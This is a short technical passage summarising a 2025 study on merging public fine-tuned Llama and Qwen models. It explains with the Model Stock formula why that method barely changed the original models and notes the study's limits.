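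Developers can also merge fine-tuned models that other people have published. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models, merged random subsets of them, and scored the results on 16 standard benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the simplest method, reliably beat both the original model and every fine-tuned version, and its mean gain was generally below 1%. They define task arithmetic as adding up the fine-tuning updates rather than averaging them, so this gain is not direct evidence for weight averaging.

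Model Stock hardly changed the original models. Its formula gives a likely reason. For $N$ networks whose updates have a mean cosine similarity of $c$, the average of the fine-tuned weights receives a share of

$$t=\frac{Nc}{1+(N-1)c}.$$

With 12 networks and a similarity of 0.01, $t$ is 0.11, so the merged model stays close to the original. Public models trained for different purposes may well have updates this dissimilar.

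The study measures general benchmark scores and does not test robustness to distribution shift. The fine-tuned versions were trained on many different datasets, so a benchmark could resemble the training data of one version but not another.
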